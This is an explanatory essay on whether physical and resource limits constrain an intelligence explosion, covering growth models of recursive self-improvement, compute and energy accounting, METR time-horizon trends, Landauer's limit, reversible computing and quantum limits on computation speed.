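# Physical and resource limits on an intelligence explosion

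## What an intelligence explosion is and where limits enter

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes from AI systems doing the work of improving AI. Researchers call the process in which each system helps to build a better successor recursive self-improvement. This process doesn't necessarily lead to an explosion, because progress may hold steady or gradually stop if each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Progress also depends on chips and electricity, which take money and time to supply, and physics limits how much computation can be done with a given amount of energy.

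### Good's argument and the resource objection

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still, until human intelligence was far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

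He expected the machine to be expensive. Simulating every neuron of a brain might cost $100 billion, at $10 a neuron, and he doubted that anyone would spend more than about £100 million before seeing the machine work. But he guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the spending would probably make it ultraintelligent. He also recognized that a machine could improve itself beyond recognition "by acquiring new equipment" as well as through better design.

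The argument needs a premise that Good did not spell out, which is that each improvement must make the next at least as easy. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how it could fail, a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than its maker, but the series never gets more than about 21 percent above its starting point. The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not better designers. Chalmers replies that the thesis need not hold forever. A hundred generations would do, if that is enough to reach superintelligence, meaning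 AI far above the human level. Whether the thesis holds over even a short run is an empirical question, and Good's argument provides no evidence on it.

Jeff Hawkins, the designer of the PalmPilot hand-held computer, objected to the idea of an intelligence explosion because resources are limited. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong, reproduces his remarks to the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Hawkins argued that a computer that could design computers that are faster than itself might speed up progress for a while. But it would not lead to infinitely fast computers, or even to computers faster than anything humans could ever build, because there are limits to how big and fast a computer can be. "Exponential growth requires the exponential consumption of resources (matter, energy, and time)", he said, and all of these run out.

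The usual reply is that limits exist but are far off. According to the LessWrong page, the limits "easily allow the intelligence required to transform the solar system". Chalmers thinks human processing is unlikely to be close to what physics permits. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, adds that Good's claim was about how the explosion begins and did not require endless growth. A rise to 100 or 1,000 times the human level would be enough to count as an explosion, and a factor of 1,000 is only about ten doublings. Loosemore estimates that if the 1,000-fold increase were entirely in speed of thought, an AI physicist could go from school physics to inventing relativity in a day.

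This exchange settles little. Neither Hawkins nor the replies give a figure for where the limits lie, and Chalmers offers his view only "on the face of it". Hawkins's premise also needs correcting. Computers have become more efficient, so their resource use need not grow in proportion to what they can do.

### Effective compute

To put progress in hardware and in software on one scale, researchers use effective compute: physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Splitting the physical part in two gives

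effective compute = software efficiency × operations per joule × energy supplied to the chips

Software efficiency is a ratio. If last year's method counts as 1, a method that reaches the same result with half the operations counts as 2. The usual unit for operations is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. The middle factor is the number of FLOP the chips perform per joule of energy. The last factor is the energy used, which is electrical power multiplied by time.

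According to the research group Epoch AI, the data centre that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, and uses about 1.1 gigawatts. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in a number format common in training, so the site could perform about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second, or about 6 × 10¹¹ per joule. In a day at full capacity, it would use 9.5 × 10¹³ joules and perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

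Suppose researchers find a training method that needs a third of the operations, new chips perform twice as many operations per joule, and the site draws 50 percent more power. Physical computation rises by 2 × 1.5, or threefold. Effective compute rises by 3 × 2 × 1.5, or ninefold, for 50 percent more energy. The gap in Hawkins's premise is that energy use must grow as fast as effective compute only once software and chips have stopped improving. A weaker form of his conclusion still holds, because software and chip efficiency may have limits of their own.

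Capability can grow much more slowly than effective compute. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* cites a 2022 finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential improvements in hardware had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Each doubling of the hardware added about the same amount of performance. If general intelligence behaves like that, Loosemore's thousandfold rise would take far more than a thousandfold rise in effective compute. That conclusion would depend heavily on how intelligence is measured, and there is no agreed scale.

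### Three feedback loops and their delays

AI systems could work on any of the three factors. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe three loops that roughly match these factors.

In the software loop, AI systems improve training algorithms, training data and methods for using finished models. Better software makes better AI, which then finds further software improvements, all on the same chips. The main delay is training each new model, which takes about three months according to a 2025 estimate, though some refinements to an existing model take only days.

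In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. The same number of factories then makes better chips. The delay is many months, because manufacturers have to fit the new technology into their factories and then print a useful stock. It is much shorter for a new Nvidia design, which manufacturers can often start printing immediately, than for a better ASML machine, which engineers must first build and install.

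The chip production loop increases the number of chips. AI and robots take over chip production, from mining raw materials to building and running the factories, and the extra chips train and run better AI. More chips can turn more energy into computation if power stations supply enough of it, but a new chip factory takes years to build.

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies already have the data and workflows needed to automate it. Chip research depends on physical experiments and on know-how passed from master to apprentice. Automating chip production requires capable robots. The feedback loops would also build on each other, with software research continuing as factories multiply. No physical law fixes the length of the delays, and better AI might well shorten them.

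Projections of an intelligence explosion can easily leave out delays. Chalmers quotes a 1996 sketch by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, who no longer endorses it. In it, computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time, and then the designers become AIs that run on the computers they design. The next doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, so infinitely many fit inside four years. The twentieth would take about two minutes. The industry cannot come close to designing, printing and installing a generation of chips in that time, so the schedule would break down long before speed approached any limit set by physics.

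### What the computing power is for

An AI company has to divide its chips among three jobs. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a model for release. Experimental compute tests research ideas, mostly in trial runs. Inference compute runs finished models for customers or the company's own staff.

Final training runs account for the smaller part of AI companies' spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of about $5 billion. At the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts before going public, the shares were 22.6 percent of $141 million and 12.3 percent of $216 million. Final runs' share of the operations performed is probably higher than their share of spending, because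 experiments leave chips idle more often. Companies also spend heavily on inference. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

Recursive self-improvement uses all three kinds of compute. AI systems doing research need inference compute to think, experimental compute to test their ideas, and training compute to produce a better successor. Inference is already becoming a research input in its own right. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 estimates that the use of coding agents (AI systems that write and test programs) by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. When the stock of chips is fixed, these uses compete, because a chip that is running an AI researcher cannot at the same time test that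 researcher's ideas.

### Ceiling and speed

Whether physics and resources allow an intelligence explosion depends on two questions. The first is how much effective compute the laws of nature and the available matter and energy permit. The second is how fast AI systems and their makers could approach that limit. Hawkins raised an objection on each. His point about matter and energy concerns the limit itself. He also said that intelligent machines, like people, need time to train in each field of expertise, which would slow progress even if there were no upper limit.

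The height of a ceiling on effective compute and the speed of growth towards it can vary independently. If the ceiling were a million times today's level, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, reaching it would take about twenty doublings. By Forethought's rough conversion, that increase of six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) is worth two jumps in capability the size of the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 model to GPT-4. Loosemore contrasts a first human-level AI that takes five years to double its intelligence with one that takes two months. If effective compute doubled at those rates, it would reach the ceiling in a century or in three years and four months, respectively. Raising the ceiling to a trillion times today's level would not change how long either takes to reach a million times.

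The ceiling affects speed in one indirect way. If progress is already accelerating, a higher ceiling gives it longer to accelerate, so Forethought expects a higher peak rate. But a higher ceiling cannot start an acceleration. That depends on how much each round of research yields and how long each round takes, and no law of physics fixes either number.

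## When feedback gives exponential growth, faster growth or a stall

Most mathematical models of self-improvement start from one equation, which relates how fast an AI system improves to how capable it already is:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is some measure of capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent p determines how much faster a better system improves. If p is 0, doubling capability leaves the rate of improvement unchanged. If p is 1, the rate doubles, and if p is 2, it quadruples.

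### The growth exponent

When p is exactly 1, A rises by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. This growth can be slow. A 2018 post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 percent interest. The balance grows exponentially but takes 70 years to double.

When p is below 1, A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls, so each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises and growth is super-exponential. Each doubling takes less time than the last by a fixed factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, at the end of which A reaches infinity. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and growth towards it is singular growth.

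Small differences in p have large effects. In the table, A starts at 1, with an initial growth rate that would double it every year if growth were exponential.

| p | Type of growth | Time for a millionfold rise | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 1.4 million years | never |
| 0.5 | quadratic | 2,900 years | never |
| 1 | exponential | 20 years | never |
| 1.2 | singular | 6.8 years | 7.2 years |
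| 2 | singular | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |

In the last row, A passes a million about 45 seconds before it becomes infinite, so the equation has probably stopped describing anything real by then.

Progress never stops completely in any of these cases, because kA^p is always positive. Chalmers's series of shrinking gains, by contrast, levels off 21 percent above its starting point. The equation rules out a stall only because its form is so simple, and modeling a true stall requires an extra term for whatever is running out.

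The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how recent models arrive at a value for p. They borrow a 1995 model of research by the economist Charles Jones, in which

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is positive, because the easiest discoveries come first. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is slower than exponential. But if AI does the research and A is the efficiency of its software, L is the available computation C multiplied by A. Putting L = CA into the equation and holding C fixed gives p = 1 + λ − β. Progress on a fixed stock of chips therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning the extra AI labour more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find. For software,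 researchers usually estimate a related number, the returns to research, which is above 1 exactly when p is.

This describes only a growing number of AI researchers who are no more intelligent than the first. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### Between exponential and singular growth

The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised at how little it takes to produce a singularity. In Moravec (1999), *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, computers create all new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, and each addition to knowledge multiplies their speed. Speed then becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec thought the second assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker versions. Growth was exponential when speed was proportional to knowledge,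 but speed again became infinite at a finite date when it was proportional to the square of knowledge.

Four years later, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he found that any exponent above 1 gives a singularity, though it comes later the closer the exponent is to 1. He also found a formula for growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity.

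Ord explains what separates these cases by replacing kA^p with a general function f(A), the rate of improvement at level A. Growth is super-exponential if f(A)/A, the growth rate as a proportion of A, eventually exceeds every fixed level. For a singularity, the whole climb must also take a finite time. A small rise dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the total is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity.

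If this integral is finite, there is a singularity at t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. (Both results assume that f(A) stays positive all the way up.)

With f(A) = A log A, growth is super-exponential, but the integral is infinite, so A is finite on every date. Capability squares at regular intervals, for example from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536, and its percentage growth rate rises without limit. Research could follow this pattern if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. According to Ord, the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he could not see how "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing" could come from a finite world.

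If improvement is continuous, this kind of growth occurs only within a narrow range. A singularity occurs if A grows at a rate proportional to A(log A)², but not if the rate is proportional to A log A. The range is much wider when the model includes the time each improvement takes.

### Improvement in steps

Self-improvement comes in steps, because AI systems have to finish one improvement before it can help with the next. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume climbs in steps of that length. People hear a continuous howl because these steps are short, but a step in AI research can take months or years.

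The generation time is the time for one trip round the loop. If it never drops below some positive minimum, singular growth is impossible. For example, suppose f(A) = A². In the continuous equation, A starts at 1, grows at a rate of A² per year and becomes infinite after exactly one year. If A² is instead added at the end of each one-year step, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. This is extraordinarily fast, but A stays finite because each step adds a finite amount and only finitely many steps happen before any given date.

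A singularity therefore requires generation times that shrink towards zero, and they have to shrink quickly. Let Tₙ be the duration of the nth loop and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- ΣTₙ is finite, so that infinitely many loops fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over infinitely many steps in a finite journey.
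- ΣΔAₙ is infinite, so that the gains add up to more than any fixed level. This is the boundlessness condition.

If the loops take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on (Tₙ = 1/n), the Zeno condition fails because the total time grows without limit. It grows slowly, taking more than 12,000 loops to reach ten years. If the loop times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, the total is finite.

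Exceeding one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other. If the nth loop takes time 1/n, there is no singularity even if every loop multiplies A by 2^A. Shortening the nth loop's time to 1/n^1.01 produces a singularity even if that loop adds only 1/n to A. Singular growth therefore depends much more on how fast the loops become than on how much each one increases A.

Forecasts usually report doubling times, which combine the two. In the A² example, the fifth year contains nearly eleven doublings, or one every 34 days, and the doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero even though the generation time stays at one year. Doubling times shrink in all super-exponential growth, whether or not it is heading for a singularity.

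### Solomonoff's example with a floor and a ceiling

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published one of the earliest calculations of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. He assumed the rate of this decline was proportional to the number of computer scientists, and calculated what would happen once equally capable machines joined them. If society spent enough each year to buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, the equations reached infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, but he still thought a hundredfold growth in the scientific community was very likely within the 11 years.

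In Ord's simpler version, AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next ones take 1 year, 6 months and so on, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 sketch, and speed reaches infinity at year 4. Both of Ord's conditions hold, because the generation times add up to four years and every loop doubles A.

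The example changes if each generation takes at least a month and capability can double only 20 times, an increase of about six orders of magnitude. Both limits are illustrative. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 3.9 years in total. The sixth would otherwise take three weeks, but it and the remaining fourteen each take the minimum of one month. These fifteen doublings add 15 months, so growth ends at about year 5.1.

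The one-month floor on doubling time removes the infinity and makes growth exponential for the last fifteen doublings, but it delays reaching the ceiling by only a little more than a year. A longer floor causes a much greater delay. The climb takes 12 years if the minimum doubling time is six months, and 21 years if it is one year. Without any feedback, at a steady two years per doubling, it would take 40 years. Raising the ceiling from 20 doublings to 40, with the one-month floor, would add only 20 months.

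The halving schedule is optimistic because it assumes that faster computers speed up every part of the work on the next ones. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined chip engineers who had to work on old computers, and asked how much that would delay the next generation of chips. He thought the delay would be small because computer speed was not what limited their work.

Ord expects every feedback loop to have a minimum duration. A loop can take decades, as in developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, or seconds, as in rewriting the program that surrounds a model and gives it tools. The short loops change only a small part of the system, so they would probably soon run out of improvements if the rest stayed the same.

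Training a new model is a medium-length feedback loop. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much retraining would slow an acceleration. In its central case without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to a p of about 1.2. Retraining raises the number to six, because developers have to use one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better one. This works only if they can divide the training among chips well enough to finish that quickly.

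Retraining has a larger effect if full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs still take 100 days. In one such simulation, it lengthens the time to infinity from about 5 months to about 16. Neither version of the simulation sets a minimum training time, so retraining delays the singularity in the model but doesn't prevent it. A minimum would prevent it, as in Ord's theorem.

### S-curves and the height of the ceiling

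In the worked example growth runs at full speed into the ceiling and stops. Most real processes slow down as they approach a limit, and the simplest equation for this is the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling on A. When A is 1 percent of K, the factor (1 − A/K) equals 0.99 and growth is almost exactly exponential. When A reaches half of K, the percentage growth rate has fallen by half, and at 90 percent of K it has fallen to a tenth of its initial value. The graph of A over time is an S-curve, and its steepest point, the inflection, comes at half the final height.

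If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, A is still below 1 percent of the ceiling after thirteen doublings. The slowdown would be hard to see in any data by then, because almost all of it happens in the last few doublings.

Ord combines the floor and the ceiling into a sequence of phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth. As AI takes over the work, generation times shrink and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then finally slows towards a plateau. He assumes here that each loop improves A by a constant proportion. If each loop added only a constant amount, progress at the minimum generation time would be linear.

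An intelligence explosion doesn't require endless growth, as Loosemore pointed out, so the common objection that every exponential ends doesn't rule one out. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection with the example of bacteria, which multiply exponentially until they reach the edge of their dish. It concludes that predicting exponential growth in AI means predicting that there will be no constraints at all. But growth can be exponential and still have a limit, and the limit can be far off. Bacteria in a dish a thousand times as wide would also reach an edge, but only after multiplying much more.

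The post accepts that what matters is when the curve flattens, and predicts that this will happen within about a factor of ten of human knowledge, because chip progress is slowing, AI companies have already used much of the best training text, and experiments take time. These may all be real constraints, but the post doesn't calculate how far AI could get under any of them. One commenter agrees about the S-curve but expects it to level off far above the human level, noting that neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, far slower than computer circuits, and that human heads have to fit through the birth canal. Those facts show that the brain evolved under limits that don't apply to machines, but they don't establish how high the curve would go either.

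METR, a research organization, measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. It had found exponential growth in time horizons since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. They found that the inflection point, where the curve begins to flatten, had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They noted that the data alone could not rule out either curve.

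Later results went against the S-curve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that the longest measured horizon in January 2026 was about five hours. By early March it was about 12 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

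Ge and colleagues also offered a model that is harder to refute. It multiplies two S-curves, one for basic language ability and one for the more recent training of models to reason step by step. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can keep rising roughly exponentially until the last of them bends. In that case, a steady exponential is a series of separate breakthroughs, and extrapolating it assumes there will be more of them. Their fit put the bend in reasoning at June 2026, and METR's figures for November show no bend. But a further technique may have been sustaining the growth by then, so the figures don't refute the general idea.

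### Exponential on which measure

Whether progress is exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. A post from CITP shows that the Elo ratings of chess programs, the standard measure of chess strength, have risen almost linearly for more than 30 years, even though computing power grew exponentially. The post argues that if designing better machines is similar, machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly.

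But Elo is a logarithmic scale. A player rated 100 points higher should score about 64 percent, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiply the odds by 1.8 again. Ord points out that the same chess history is linear in Elo and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, with no obvious reason to call either scale the true one. So chess isn't evidence for diminishing returns, even with the linear gains from hardware that Thompson and colleagues found. It isn't evidence for increasing returns either, because chess ratings don't measure how much faster better AI systems improve AI.

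Time horizons have a similar problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, comparing each task's estimated difficulty for AI with the time people needed. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that took people about 2 minutes and tasks that took 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian dispute that equal multiples represent equal progress, but not that horizons have grown exponentially.

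Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the tasks measured. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three metrics, mostly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, so companies can train models on them by trial and error. The paper found no acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, but the data there could easily have missed it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's benchmark with the work AI does inside two companies. The extrapolated time horizon, meaning the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, was 33 times the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

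Singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of scale than exponential growth is. If A goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does too. But some measures can become infinite while others stay finite. Ord's example is the average time between a machine's mistakes, which becomes infinite if the machine reaches 100 percent reliability, and that is not impossible. Time horizons are somewhat similar. An infinite horizon would mean perfect performance on the kind of task METR uses, but other abilities, such as creativity, might still be far behind.

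### Why data cannot settle whether growth is singular

Growth in METR's time horizons has sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, estimated it at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November also implies growth of about tenfold a year.

A growth rate can keep rising without leading to a singularity. Ord describes a measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential but A would never become infinite. The blow-up and Zeno conditions depend on the whole future of the process, and faster growth later can offset slow growth over one stretch. No finite run of data can establish or rule out a singularity without an assumption about the form of the curve.

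Even if the form of the equation were settled, the data would have to be implausibly precise to distinguish a singularity from exponential growth. Moravec's equation with an exponent of 1.01 leads to a singularity. But if an exponential starts at the same level and growth rate, then by the time it has risen 22,000-fold, Moravec's curve has risen 38,000-fold, so the two are less than one doubling apart after more than fourteen doublings. The 12-hour horizon that Cotra reports had a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is more than three doublings wide.

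Measured returns are still some evidence. Ord would count a p above 1 over some range as a point in favour of an explosion, and a p below 1 as a point against. He would also look at how p is changing, and at how far and how quickly generation times can fall. Generation times are easier to observe than the shape of a curve. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report theirs, especially for initial training and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

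## What known physics permits and what only new physics would change

Four physical limits apply to any computer: the least heat it can give off when it erases information, the fastest rate at which a given amount of energy can perform operations, the most information that fits into a given space, and the top speed of signals between its parts. Physicists have calculated a value for each. The heat limit is by far the closest to present technology.

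### Landauer's limit on erasing information

Rolf Landauer's *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961) argues that a computer must give off some heat whenever it erases information, however well engineers build it. Landauer, a physicist at IBM, pictured a bit as a particle in one of two dips separated by a hump, with the left dip standing for 0 and the right for 1. Resetting the bit means moving the particle to the right dip, wherever it started. Someone who knew it was on the left could push it over the hump and recover all the energy on the way down. But a 1 would need a different procedure from a 0, and a computer normally treats all data the same way. Without friction, no single push can do both jobs, because the laws of mechanics also work backwards, and the reversed push would have to send a particle from one starting point to two different places.

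Resetting halves the number of states the bit could be in. That lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.693. Total entropy cannot fall, according to the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At an absolute temperature T, each erased bit therefore releases heat of at least

kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) converts this limit into FLOP. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one loses 8 bits, and the paper allows about 2 more for intermediate steps. At 10 erasures per FLOP, the limit is about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, several orders of magnitude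 beyond present chips.

A reliable switch probably needs more than the minimum. In one of Landauer's models, random thermal motion leaves the particle in the wrong dip with probability e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy the switch gives off. Limiting these errors to one in 10²⁰ requires an E of 46 kT, about 66 times the minimum. This result applies to one kind of device and is not a law of nature, but it would lower the ceiling by the same factor for chips that work this way.

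Because the limit is proportional to temperature, a colder chip can erase bits using less energy. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that flips using an estimated five times the minimum energy at −269°C, where the minimum is about 72 times lower than at room temperature. But a refrigerator has to pump the heat into a warm room. Even a perfect one would use about 71 joules of work for each joule it removed, which cancels the advantage exactly, and real refrigerators use more. Cooling the chip therefore saves energy only if the surroundings are cold too. At about 3 kelvin, the temperature of the background radiation in space, a joule would erase a hundred times as many bits as on Earth.

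*Landauer's Principle* (2016), a set of notes last revised in 2025, calls the principle "somewhat disputed". Charles Bennett, who worked with Landauer at IBM, answers several critics in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*. One proposal for erasing a bit without releasing the minimum heat the principle requires is to run one reversible program if the bit is 0 and another if it is 1, then return to the start. Bennett replies that the two paths merge when they return, so the machine erases the record of which one it took.

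Other critics say Landauer's principle only restates the second law of thermodynamics. Bennett largely agrees, but this hardly weakens the principle as a limit on computers, because it is then as secure as the second law. *On Landauer's principle and bound for infinite systems* (2017) reports that experiments have also confirmed the principle's predictions.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, which a computer doesn't have to do at every step. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the output doesn't show which. A gate that keeps its inputs alongside the result loses no information. Landauer described such a gate in 1961, but he thought it would be of little use because the machine would fill up with intermediate results, and clearing them would release the heat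 it had saved.

In *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973), Bennett showed how a machine could compute without erasing information. The machine computes forward while recording every step, then copies the answer into blank memory, which loses no information. It then runs the computation backward, and each backward step reversibly removes one entry from the record, until the memory holds only the original input and the answer. Landauer accepted this after some months. In *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding* (1994), he wrote that he had assumed "quite incorrectly" that such a machine could only look up answers in a table.

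Avoiding erasure removes the fixed minimum, but a machine driven by random thermal motion must still give off some energy to make progress. Bennett imagined such a machine, a computer made of chemical reactions in which each step can go forward or backward at random. His example from nature is the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, which can run in either direction. If each forward step gives off an energy ε well below kT, the computation runs at about ε/kT of its full speed. At 1 percent of kT per step, it runs at about 1 percent of full speed, and the heat per step approaches zero only as the speed does. In principle, a frictionless computer built from colliding billiard balls could avoid this trade-off, but only if nothing outside disturbed it.

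Reversible computing also needs more memory. Bennett's basic method takes about twice as many steps as an ordinary computation, and its record grows with every step. In a later talk, Bennett compared the record to stepping stones across a river, where a stone can be laid or lifted only if the one before it is in place. By lifting some stones along the way, a machine can do the work of 2^m ordinary steps in 3^m reversible ones while storing only about m intermediate results. For about a million ordinary steps (m = 20), it stores around 20 results instead of a million but takes 3.5 billion steps, 3,300 times as many. *Separations of reversible and irreversible space-time complexity classes* conjectures that no general method can avoid this combined overhead in time and memory. Particular algorithms could still do better.

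Reversible chips exist as prototypes. In August 2025 the London company Vaire Computing tested one called Ice River, in which voltages rise and fall gradually and a power supply on the chip recovers part of the energy for the next operation. It used around 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a set of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, a circuit that adds numbers. If the factor is the energy an ordinary circuit would use divided by the energy this one used, the adder saved 29 percent, which fits the Science News figure.

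That is less than Vaire had hoped for in May, when it told Fortune that early tests suggested it could halve the electricity many computations need (Kahn, 2025). Its technology chief, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the team had deliberately kept the first chip's logic simple and unoptimized, and that the second would aim for competitive performance. Nearly all the saving must come from changing voltages more gradually, because ordinary chips give off far more heat per operation than Landauer's minimum. Ice River shows that engineers can recover energy on a working chip, but it is far from testing whether they can beat Landauer's limit.

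Reversible computing saves more energy when its chips run more slowly. Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving a chip's clock speed cuts its energy use to a quarter. Twice as many chips can then do the same work for half the power. If this rule held at much lower speeds, a hundredfold saving would take a hundred times as many chips, each running at a hundredth of the speed. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes AI as the most promising use, because many processors can work on parts of one computation at once. But a chain of reasoning in which every step needs the previous result would take a hundred times as long on these chips.

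Vaire's promotional material for the AI Infra Summit describes a path to production chips this decade, and the company believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years. In 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's early chips as proof of concept. A 30 percent energy saving raises operations per joule by a factor of 1.4, or half a doubling, so the company still needs far larger gains.

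### Energy and the rate of operations

Quantum mechanics limits the speed of a computer even if it gives off no heat. To perform an operation, a machine has to move from one state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the first. A changing quantum state is a mixture of components with different energies, which drift out of step with one another over time. The more energy there is, the faster they can drift. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs a time of at least

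t = πħ/2E

to reach a distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The maximum rate is therefore 2E/πħ, or about 6 × 10³³ operations per second for each joule.

Earlier proofs limited how fast a system can change only through the spread of energies in its state. They left open the possibility that a system with low average energy but a very wide spread could change arbitrarily fast. Margolus and Levitin ruled this out. Levitin and Toffoli then showed in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (2009) that the bound combining the average and the spread is tight, so nobody can prove a stricter one from those two quantities alone.

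The full rate applies to a system that alternates between two states. Margolus and Levitin found that a system passing through a long sequence of different states can run only half as fast, at about 3 × 10³³ operations per second per joule. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total rate, because a thousand processors with a thousandth of the energy each would each run at a thousandth of the speed.

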